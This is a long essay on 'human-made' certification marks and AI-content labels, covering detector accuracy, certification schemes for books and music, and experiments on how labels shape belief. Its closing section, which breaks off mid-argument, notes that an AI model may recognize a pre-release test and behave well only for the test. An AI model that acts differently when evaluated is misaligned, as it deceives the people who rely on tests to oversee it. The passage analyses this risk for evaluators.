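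People are better at recognizing AI when they know they might encounter it. In one study, 21 women chatted with a person or an AI. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 percent of the time, and those without a warning 52 percent. Someone buying a paperback usually has no warning. Dibia cites research in which short training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. Regular practice seems to work far better. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a test in which five people who often write with AI judged 300 nonfiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once.

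How well people spot AI-generated pictures depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) gave 165 people a deliberately difficult mix of real photographs and Midjourney images, and they were right 54 percent of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from generators available in July 2025 and found an average accuracy of 85 percent. Among people who took the test on a phone, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that AI models now do better than even young adults.

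In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one from the AI service Suno and one by an independent musician. Listeners could pick one song as AI-made or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". They picked a single song in 57 percent of answers. Of those picks, 53 percent were right when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing, and 66 percent were right when the two songs were very similar. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better. Hearing a matched pair makes the judgment easier, and playlists don't provide one.

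### Marks that rest on the creator's word

The simplest kind of mark is an icon that anyone can download, such as those in HINOKODO's *Human Made* set, first released in December 2022. The icons are free, though users can choose to pay. Users may put them on anything whose finished version contains no AI-generated creative work, and the designer asks them to do so "in good faith". Nobody has to register, so a dishonest user can get an icon within a minute.

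VerifiedHuman, founded in 2023, has written standards for eight kinds of creators and a five-level scale of AI involvement. Joining is free. It doesn't scan members' work and relies on them to keep their commitments. It compares itself to Fair Trade, but a Fair Trade certifier can ask to see what an importer paid.

Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) describes the Authenticity Initiative, which gave a seal to authors who paid $50 a year and pledged not to use AI-generated content. People do break such promises. The post recalls the case of *Bob the Wizard*, whose cover artist swore that the art involved no AI and turned out to be lying.

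The Human Authored mark has stricter requirements, including identity checks and a signed license. The Authors Guild lets each author register ten new titles a year without special permission. Its rules let authors use AI to check spelling and grammar or make an index, but not to rewrite whole sentences. They can brainstorm with AI only at "a very high level". If an author lets AI develop the characters or plot, the Guild considers the book outside the spirit of the program, even if she writes every word herself.

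The Canadian version is looser on this point. In November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened its own program under the same name for books its members had published since 2020, reasoning that hardly any machine writing existed before then. The union's *Human Authored Program* requires a legal declaration that the text is the author's own, but it accepts AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and any other use that doesn't generate text. So a novelist who got her plot from a chatbot could register the book in Canada but would be going against the Guild's rules, at least in spirit. Readers who see "Human Authored" on a cover are unlikely to know about the difference. In Harbaugh and colleagues' model, this kind of uncertainty weakens labels, and here it occurs within a single mark.

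### Publishers, detectors and editors as checkers

Books By People, a British start-up that calls its field "organic literature", certifies books through publishers, who join as members and answer questions about their AI policies. In *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, it promises a short review of how the author created each book, the history of the manuscript and a "signature analysis". A certified book gets a QR code that leads to the publisher's public profile. Margaret Atwood has endorsed the scheme.

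A review of evidence by someone other than the author is better than a pledge. But the publisher pays for membership and supplies the evidence, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. The reviewer also has no independent figure to check a manuscript's history against, whereas an organic inspector can compare a farm's grain sales with its acreage.

Other schemes run the text through detection software. *My concerns about the Authors Guild Human Authored certification*, by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, describes one called Verify My Writing. It uses a detector called Pangram to score a text from 0 to 100 and offers writers a "certified human written" seal for a score of 95 or more. When Friedman asked its founder why writers pay for something that no publisher requires, he mentioned pride and standing out in the market.

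Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, built a system called Made by Humans that checks articles before publication. According to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026), the system uses Pangram for text and identifAI for pictures, video and audio, and rates each item "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" or "Human Made". Journalists can still use AI for transcription, research and data analysis. If the software flags an item, an editor must review it but can still publish it.

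In November 2026, Press Gazette described itself as probably the first news outlet to be independently verified as human-made. "Independently" overstates the case, since Press Gazette owns half of the joint venture that developed the system. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*, notes that the announcement gave no error rates and described no outside audit. The site that published Abu-Fadel's article discloses that an AI drafted it. The badge can mean that the detectors found nothing or that an editor disagreed with them, and a reader cannot tell which.

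Some certificates go to people or companies. In April 2026 a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP listed a podcast, a newspaper columnist and a publisher among those certified by the Proudly Human scheme. A columnist's certificate presumably also covers columns he hasn't written yet, which no test can check.

### Evidence from the writing process

A certifier can also ask how the author produced the work. A cheat can fake drafts, so a tool called WritersLogic records the writing process instead, according to its developer's comment on Friedman's article. It stores only a hash of the text, so the author can use the record as evidence without revealing the book. A patient cheat could still retype a chatbot's chapters with plausible pauses, but this would take much longer than pasting them in, and that extra work makes the record a costly signal in Spence's sense.

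Authors also have to start the recording on the first page, so it doesn't help anyone with a finished manuscript. Friedman, in *IMHO writing publishing awards have difficult decisions to make regarding AI*, reports that a new certification service contacts her every month or so. She can't imagine writers widely adopting the ones that need special software, and expects writers to bear the cost of any compulsory scheme.

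The Certificate of Embodied Production does something similar for music. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), by Jeffrey Anthony, who runs the institute behind the certificate, explains that it excludes generative AI, pitch correction and software that shifts notes onto an exact beat. The institute judges recordings against this standard and can withdraw the certificate. A song with one flat note fixed by software wouldn't qualify, though few listeners would call it machine-made.

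The main schemes for text compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who can use it | Who checks the text | AI use it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Made* icons | Anyone | Nobody | None in the finished creative work | Pay what you like |
| Human Authored, US | Authors of books published in the US | Nobody, though the Guild checks identity | Spelling, grammar and very general brainstorming | Free for members, $10 a title for others |
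| Human Authored, Canada | Union members, for books since 2020 | Nobody | Anything that doesn't generate text | Union membership |
| Books By People | Member publishers | The company's reviewers | Set by the company's standards | Publisher membership |
| Verify My Writing | Individual writers | Pangram | A small amount, since the pass mark is 95 out of 100 | The writer pays |
| Made by Humans | News publishers | Pangram, then an editor | Research, transcription and data analysis | Pay per use |

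### How often detectors get it wrong

The Authors Guild says it doesn't check books because there is no reliable test. That was a strong argument in 2023, when researchers tried 14 detectors and found them neither accurate nor reliable, but it has become much weaker since.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on some 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1 recognized 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also recognized 97 percent and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other tests have also found few or no false alarms. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint,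 a moderator of a small romance-reading community, ran many web stories from before ChatGPT through Pangram, which flagged none.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three AI-text detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 4 percent overall and 10 percent of the fiction. All three caught nearly every AI text written from a short prompt. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the results. They missed about a quarter or more of the scientific writing and between 1 and 5 percent of the fiction.

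Someone who studies a detector can fool it more often. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* (June 2026), a journalist noticed that Pangram often mistook AI text for human writing if it rhymed or repeated itself. Pangram classified as human 86 percent of the 588 samples designed to exploit this. The journalist was still fairly impressed with how well it held up otherwise. Few novelists would write in rhyme to get a "human-made" mark, but the result shows that a detector's error rate depends on who is trying to beat it.

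Companies that make image generators ought to have an advantage in detecting their own images, because they can mark them. Prompted by new laws in California and the EU, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* checked 13 such companies in August 2026. Seven seemed to have no public detection tool, and only one of the existing tools recognized every image made by its own company's generator.

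Mixed work is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what to call it. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has rewritten or polished as AI prose, though in one collection the lightest edits changed only about 2 percent of the words. The best models recognized about 80 percent of such texts, and the Guild would probably certify some of those they missed. When a person writes in her own words from an AI's ideas, detection rates in a sample test ranged from 30 percent for one leading model to 98 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The Guild may therefore soon be able to enforce its objection to AI plots, at least against authors whose certifier uses a model that can detect them.

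Accuracy in tests doesn't settle individual disputes. In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for asking. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was just a few months early, but the accusation didn't stand.

### What those error rates would do to 10,000 novels

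Suppose 10,000 novels apply for a human-made mark. People wrote 8,000, and AI wrote much of the other 2,000, roughly the share that Chakrabarty and colleagues found among self-published genre novels. Suppose also that the certifier refuses every book its detector flags, and that the detector performs as well on whole books as it did on short texts.

| Error rates used | Honest authors refused | False claims passed | Marked books that are human |
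|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 in Desai and colleagues' test (0% false alarms, 3% missed) | 0 | 60 | 99.3% |
| Pangram in Epoch AI's test, with AI imitating an author (0%, 10%) | 0 | 200 | 97.6% |
| Originality.ai on fiction, with AI imitating an author (10%, 5%) | 800 | 100 | 98.6% |
| Pangram against Indicator's adversarial texts (0% assumed, 86%) | 0 | 1,720 | 82.3% |
| No detector, and every cheat signs the pledge | 0 | 2,000 | 80% |

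The findings of zero false alarms are a little too reassuring, because the true rates could be higher. Finding none in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 3,200, which would mean two or three authors wrongly refused out of 8,000. Finding none in Epoch AI's 495 passages is compatible with nearly 50 wrongly refused out of the same 8,000.

In Originality.ai's row, 98.6 percent of the marked books are written by humans, but one honest novelist in ten is refused the mark and perhaps loses her reputation. The detector's refusals become less reliable if the pledge's legal threat deters most cheats. If only 200 of the 10,000 applicants used AI, the detector would refuse 980 honest authors and 190 dishonest ones, so 84 percent of the refusals would be mistakes.

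The risk of a false flag also grows with book length. A 100,000-word novel contains 200 passages of 500 words. If a detector wrongly flags 1 passage in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, about 2 percent of human-written novels will contain at least one flagged passage. A certifier that refused a book over a single passage would reject about 160 of the 8,000 human authors. A threshold for the whole book, which Verify My Writing uses, makes more sense, but it lets an author slip in a few AI-written pages.

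Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, checking a 100,000-word novel costs $50, five times the Guild's fee for non-members. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate, and at the rate Desai and colleagues paid for it, the check would cost less than $4. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, has said it may add detection once a tool is reliable enough and would then probably have to raise its fees. At these prices, the increase might be small.

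The same models can often name the person who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. An author who publishes under a pen name may therefore be reluctant to let a model read her manuscript, although anyone can run the same test once the book is out.

### Deezer checks the tracks itself

Deezer has gone further than any of these schemes, and it doesn't need musicians to apply. It runs its own detector on uploaded music and keeps the AI tracks it finds out of its recommendations. The listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment could not have done this by ear. A detector trained on thousands of tracks by the same few generators can pick up traces in the audio that people don't hear.

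Deezer is confident enough in its detector for fully generated tracks to act on the results every day. This is a problem for critics of human-made labels, who often argue that no detector is reliable. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), for example, Cynthia Zhu, who co-founded the music company HeartMuLa, writes that "there's no detector worth trusting" for the claim that a human sang a song.

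Platform detection does have drawbacks. Deezer's mistakes affect musicians who never made any claim about their music, while a certifier checks only those who apply. Listeners also have to trust Deezer's test, just as shoppers have to trust an organic inspector. And even if listeners know that a track isn't fully AI-generated, they don't know whether a person wrote the lyrics or played the drums, so a detailed standard like Anthony's can still be useful.

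Amazon could do much the same with books, since it holds the full text of every e-book it sells. It already asks publishers to disclose AI-generated content but doesn't show shoppers the answers, as Rasenberger complains. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, checking as many books as American publishers and authors registered in 2025 would cost about $15 million, even if each had 100,000 words. Amazon may have commercial reasons not to tell customers what it finds.

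### What a signed promise is worth

Until the Guild starts testing books, its mark is only as reliable as the authors who sign for it. Rasenberger defends relying on their signatures in a long reply that Friedman published in full. Most authors are honest, she writes, and few would risk owing hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional logo. Many certification marks rely on contracts instead of tests. She also sees the mark as a way for authors to stand behind their work. One commenter on the article, who had signed up despite doubts, wrote that it made them feel less alone.

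The threat of a lawsuit is weaker in practice than the possible damages suggest. Suppose the mark would earn a dishonest author $2,000 in extra sales and a court would award $200,000 against her. Cheating would then pay only if she thought her chance of being caught and sued was below about 1 percent. But Rasenberger puts the cost of any lawsuit at six figures or more, and the author may not have $200,000. If the Guild sued in only 1 of every 100 cases it discovered and had the logo removed in the others, the average penalty per discovered case would be $2,000, the same as the author's gain. If she kept her extra earnings, cheating would pay unless she was certain to be discovered.

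Zhu proposes a cheaper version of the same idea for music. Distributors such as DistroKid, which deliver songs to streaming services, already make artists sign contracts. She suggests they add a question about how the artist used AI and close the accounts of those who lie. Anthony replies that investigations and appeals would cost distributors a lot, and that artists banned by one distributor can move to another.

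Friedman is less worried about scammers than about ordinary authors who misjudge or play down their own AI use. After talking to small presses that had run Pangram on their authors' manuscripts, she guesses that 25 to 50 percent of nonfiction books now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Her sample is informal, but it suggests that many false promises would come from people who don't think of themselves as cheats. An author can also sign a false promise honestly because, as one commenter points out, the author may not know whether a freelance editor ran a chapter through a chatbot.

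Friedman also sees no evidence that readers will pay more for a certified book. But her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, told her she would value an "entirely human authored" signal.

In *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, the novelist Bartz points out that the author of *Shy Girl* could have put the Guild's stamp on the cover, because the Guild doesn't run detection tools. A reader in a bookshop would not have known. But the independent analysis that led Hachette to cancel the novel would then also have exposed a breach of contract. A detection result can raise suspicion but carries no penalty. The Guild can sue, but at present it has to wait for someone else to find the cheating.

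## Experiments on how people read labels, missing labels and wrong labels

A mark helps only people who notice and understand it, however strictly the certifier enforces it. To see how people read marks, researchers show the same text or picture to randomly chosen groups and change only the label. Few of these experiments test human-made marks. Most test AI labels, because platforms and lawmakers adopted those first.

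### What an AI label does to belief

An AI label describes how a picture or text was made, but many people also take it as a warning that the content is false.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested labels on 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine news photographs, and six had AI-made or altered images of things that hadn't happened, such as Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six fakes, picked at random, were labelled "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The researchers then asked participants whether each event had really happened. Either label lowered belief in a fake by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no measurable difference,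 perhaps because the text under the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI.

In that test, someone who rejected every labeled post was always right, because all the AI images were fakes. Real feeds also contain accurate posts with AI illustrations. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) included such posts in an experiment with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a photograph or an AI image with a true or a false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabeled, with either a label on a photograph or no label on an AI image.

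As intended, labels helped people recognize false claims that came with AI images. People recognized 84.9 percent of these claims with labels and 82.1 percent without. But people who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims illustrated with AI images, and more of the false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true from false. They accepted 41 percent of true claims with labels and 43 percent without, and 28 percent of false claims in both cases.

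*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports a loss of belief in true claims. In its two survey experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images reduced people's belief in political posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were accurate.

In an experiment from China published in 2026, a notice about AI-generated content lowered the credibility of accurate health posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated eight short posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated debunked rumors on subjects such as washing food and preventing eye disease. A random selection of the posts had the notice, in red, at the top.

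The researchers suggest that people think of AI as objective but cold, which makes false posts that sound factual more believable and true posts that need explanation less believable. They also mention China's optimism about AI. Another possible explanation is that the label merely made people less sure of themselves. In a pretest, the researchers had kept only false posts that people rated between 1.5 and 2.5 and accurate posts rated above 3.5, so greater uncertainty would pull both kinds toward the middle of the scale and produce the same result. The experiment used four posts of each kind, and labels reduced belief in false claims in the German and US-EU experiments, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

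Labels affect people's opinions less than their view of the text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a news article about a proposed policy on a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, half of whom saw it with an AI label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy, but not their support for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy arguments labeled as coming from an AI model or a human expert, or with no stated author. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, regardless of the label, even though nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The AI label's wording may have made the arguments more persuasive, since it described the model as an "expert".

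Topic and wording explain some of the other disagreements. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) tested 207 people and found that news labeled as AI-made seemed less credible than news under a journalist's byline on every topic, but people were less willing to share it only when it was political. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 105 students labels of three lengths. Students found the longest, which named the AI model and warned that the picture might not show real events, clearer and more trustworthy, but they believed the pictures just as much and were just as likely to like or share them. Giving a reason for using AI may matter more than adding detail. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to a generated news picture if the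 outlet explained that it was protecting someone's privacy than if it cited lower costs. Even then, they trusted the outlet less than one that used a photograph.

### Labels that people don't take in

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same real article about protests in California, from the academic news site The Conversation. The picture was either a news agency's photograph or a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E, and it appeared with or without a line giving its source. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they were asked whether the picture was AI-generated.

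| Picture | Thought it was AI | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, with the agency's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with a label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The differences in newsletter requests are small enough to be chance, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 8 percentage points. Readers' mistakes about the images, shown in the other column, may explain this. Nearly half of the people who saw a genuine photograph thought it was AI, and nearly half of those who saw a labeled AI image thought it was a photograph. On average, they had spent more than a minute and a half on the page.

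Adena and colleagues then separated people who had correctly judged whether their picture was AI-generated or a photograph from people who were wrong. The AI image cut newsletter requests by about 10 percentage points among those who were right and raised them by about 10 points among those who were wrong. These are the same effect, because people who were wrong about an AI image thought it was a photograph, and vice versa. In both groups, people who believed they had seen a photograph asked for the newsletter more often.

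The order of the questions weakens this as evidence that suspicion of AI drives readers away. People said what they thought of the picture after they had decided about the newsletter, so readers who liked the article may have been more likely to assume that its picture was real. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a similar pattern in art, where people tend to credit unlabelled works they like to human artists. The data can't show whether the liking or the belief comes first.

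Adena and colleagues partly addressed this problem by isolating the change in belief caused by the randomly assigned source lines. People whom those lines made more likely to believe AI was involved rated the site's quality lower, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether they changed. The experiment used only one article, one picture and one reputable site.

### What people infer from a missing label

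In the German experiment, people who saw labels on some posts believed the unlabeled posts slightly more, by about 2 points out of 100, or a fifth of the label's direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an implied authenticity effect. It resembles the "implied truth effect" that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 for warnings on false headlines, where the effect on headlines without warnings was about a third of the direct effect. The implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

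Some of the extra trust in unlabeled posts is deserved, because six of the nine were genuine, compared with six of all 12 posts. Someone who knew this but couldn't judge the pictures should have raised their confidence in an unlabeled post from 50 to 67 percent, far more than people did. Confidence rose by 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for unlabeled fakes, but the second rise could be chance, and the experiment was too small to establish that the two differ.

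The undeserved belief that unlabeled fakes gain becomes a problem when a platform misses most of its fakes. If labeling lowers belief in each labeled fake by 9 points and raises belief in each unlabeled one by 2 points, it reduces average belief in fakes only when the platform catches more than about 17 percent of them. If the increase is 1.1 points, the lower estimate, the platform has to catch about 11 percent. Instagram labeled 14 percent of the AI posts in Indicator's March 2026 audit, which is between the two thresholds. But this calculation extrapolates from an experiment that labeled half of the fakes, and people who rarely see a label may infer less from a missing one.

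*It Works When It Works* found almost no such effect overall. Researchers showed people labeled AI images, then unlabeled ones, and measured how strongly people believed that humans had made the unlabeled ones. The researchers attribute the near-zero change to two influences that cancel out. The labels implied that the unlabeled images were authentic, but they also reminded people that AI images were in circulation, which made them more suspicious of everything. This result concerns unlabeled AI images, for which the German estimate was also indistinguishable from zero, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

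The two experiments had different results for labeled images. In *It Works When It Works*, a label made people think that humans had been less involved in making an image, but it didn't change whether they thought the image was true. In the German experiment, a label made participants less likely to think that the event shown had happened. The choice of pictures may explain the difference, since all the labeled posts in the German experiment showed fabricated events, some of them hard to believe.

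### What happens when the label is wrong

People seem to believe a wrong label about as readily as a right one. The labels in *It Works When It Works* reduced perceived human involvement whether or not AI had made the image. An AI label on a genuine photograph can therefore lead viewers to give the photographer less credit for her work, and they have no way to notice the mistake.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested mislabeling in their third group. When a third of the AI images had no label, people were less likely to recognize that false claims shown with AI images were false than when every AI image had a label. They were also more willing to believe the true claims. In both cases, they treated the missing label as a reason to believe the post. Wrongly labeling a third of the photographs had no detectable effect on how well people judged the claims shown with photographs. That may be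 reassuring, or two wrongly labeled photographs out of six may have been too few to shift the average.

Participants described themselves as much less forgiving. In small group discussions before the main experiment, one person said that a single wrong label would end their trust in the system. In the survey, 897 people who had seen labels were asked which mistake was worse. About 47 percent thought wrongly labeling a genuine picture and missing an AI one were equally bad, 34 percent thought missing an AI image was worse, and 17 percent thought labeling a genuine picture was worse. The people who saw wrong labels still kept relying on them, but they had little chance to do otherwise because nobody told them which labels were wrong until the end.

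Despite all this, people like AI labels. Three-quarters of the same 897 people wanted them on real platforms, and only 13.5 percent didn't.

### What honesty costs the sender

People who use AI have to decide whether to admit it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people a short text by someone called JT that argued for remote work, presented as either a work email or a social media post. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had refined it with an AI tool, or had left the writing entirely to AI. They rated how trustworthy JT seemed on a seven-point scale.

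| Who wrote the text | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Readers also said they would be less likely to use the AI-only text when forming their own opinion. Yet when the researchers asked about AI use in general, people rated disclosure as important (5.40 out of 7) and didn't expect it to put them off. On a scale where 4 meant that disclosure would make no difference, the average answer was 4.17, which is slightly favorable.

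Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox, because people ask for honesty and then punish it. The paradox is milder than it sounds, because the general question was about someone who had used AI *to help* write a text. The matching row of the table shows no significant penalty in an email and a drop of about 0.8 points in a social media post. The large penalty applied when JT had let a machine express his opinion with no oversight, and people could reasonably think less of him for that.

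There are two other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The researchers revealed how JT had written the text, so he got no credit for disclosing this himself. Every group was also told something about the author, so the experiment can't separate a penalty for using AI from a bonus for writing by hand.

Dibia, however, cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. Trust fell even among those who already suspected AI use, so writers may lose trust by admitting what readers have already guessed.

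People have a reason to hide AI use when readers can't detect it. Suppose a social media author loses 0.8 points of trust by admitting AI help, and 1.4 points, the loss for a text written by AI alone, if someone exposes him. He can then expect to lose less trust by hiding it unless he thinks the chance of exposure is above about 55 percent. He would probably lose more than 1.4 points if he were caught in a lie, which would lower that threshold, but a reader of a short post has almost no way to catch him.

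### Whether a human-made mark adds value

A human-made mark should be worth something if people value human work more than AI work, and in many experiments they do. Dibia cites one in which 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when they were labelled as AI-made. In another, readers preferred news articles they believed a person had written, even though the computer-written ones had scored higher for credibility when nobody knew the source.

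Most of these experiments compare a human label with an AI label, but book buyers usually compare a marked book with an unmarked one. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) included that comparison. Each of its 254 participants read one of two stories of about 200 words, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or given no author label. On average, evaluations didn't differ systematically between the three groups. With about 85 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a modest difference.

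People did imagine more effort behind a story with the human label. They guessed that it had taken around two and a half hours to write, far longer than the same story with an AI label. People who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more, though that is a correlation. If the link is causal, the label works by making readers imagine the writer's effort, and it might matter more for a novel that took years than for 200 words.

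Participants in these experiments did not pay for anything. Bidders in the art auctions that McGurk and Khachaturov cite paid less for AI work, but *Beauty Is Human* still lists the effect of reliable disclosure on willingness to pay as a question for future studies.

It is also unclear whether the mark would keep its value if people doubted it. All of these experiments presented the label as fact, and nobody told participants that some authors lie. The photograph in Adena and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a doubted mark. Its credit line named the agency and the photographer, about as clear a claim of human origin as news pictures carry. Of the people shown the credit, 43 percent still thought the picture was AI-generated, only 4 points fewer than without it. Some of them may not have read the line, and others may not have believed it. The newsletter gained nearly 3 points,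 which could be chance.

A human-made mark might also repair the damage that missing AI labels do. In Pennycook's work on headlines, adding a "Verified" label to headlines that had passed a check removed the undeserved trust in headlines without any label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying "Human-made" in the same way. But the headline labels were all correct, and fact-checkers can check headlines. If people could label their own work "Human-made", fakes might get the label too.

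In a 2019 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and described some as AI-written. The description lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, a result the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Most shops and feeds now contain such a mixture, and the experiment suggests that marks matter most where honest and dishonest sellers appear together.

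### When doubt lets people dismiss real evidence

If people know that anything can be fake, someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as false. The main ones ran in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Participants read about or watched a real embarrassing or insensitive remark by one of four politicians. Some then read a reply attributed to the politician, which either pointed out how hard it is to know what is true or accused opponents of spreading false stories.

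When the story was text, both the appeal to uncertainty and the attack on opponents raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with no reply. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When the story was video, neither reply helped in February 2021. In November 2022 the attack on opponents gained the politician a little support, but the appeal to uncertainty still gained none. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two dates, which may explain the change. However, the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong.

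Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large effect from falsely calling a video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read an invented statement from the politician, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

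That number may overstate what the lie gains, because it comes from a comparison with an apology, and a politician who apologizes for being drunk has admitted to it. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the difference came from people becoming more inclined to think the video was fake. The rest may have more to do with how badly people received the apology. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, which is a better measure of its benefit.

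The ratings of the video itself are more worrying. Viewers rated how manipulated it seemed from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. One politician's footage was genuine, but its average rating was 4.09 even when he had apologized, and 5.21 when he claimed it was a deepfake. The data come from early 2024, and AI video has become far more convincing since then.

Calling the evidence fake didn't lower people's trust in the media overall, although those who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gain. But fact-checking works only on people who trust the fact-checker. No group in either study saw a signed provenance record, so the experiments don't show whether one would persuade people who are already unsure.

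### What a ten-minute experiment cannot measure

Participants in these experiments look at each label because the researchers put it in front of them, whereas people on a phone scroll past. Most participants also see each label only once. Chen and colleagues warn that labels may lose their effect as people get used to them, as earlier research on fake-news warnings suggests.

The samples are also younger and more comfortable online than the public. The German participants were 31 on average, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older participants were more inclined to believe the pictures, so researchers know least about the people most likely to be fooled.

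The results may also become outdated quickly. In a US experiment from December 2023, the words "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half the drop that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured in Germany 16 months later. The country, the pictures and the public's experience of AI had all changed, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

The biggest gap in this research is how trust changes after people spend months seeing labels that are often wrong. The focus groups suggest that it would collapse after a few visible mistakes. The history of web seals suggests that it could last for years, because TRUSTe's customers and Twitter's users rarely found out that a particular mark had misled them. The answer may depend on the label. People would notice within hours if a platform failed to label a picture of a politician with six fingers, but they might never find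 out that a machine wrote a novel marked "human-made", and could go on trusting the mark long after it had stopped being reliable.

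## An AI model's good behavior as a trust signal

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests how the model behaves, for example by giving it a task it could finish more easily by cheating. If the model behaves well, people treat that as a trust signal and infer that it will also behave well in use. But a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for the test, much as an organic farmer can tidy up when he knows which day the inspector is coming.

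### What a passed test is worth

Call a model unsafe if it would sometimes do something seriously harmful in real use. The value of a passed test depends on this ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of safe models that pass / share of unsafe models that pass

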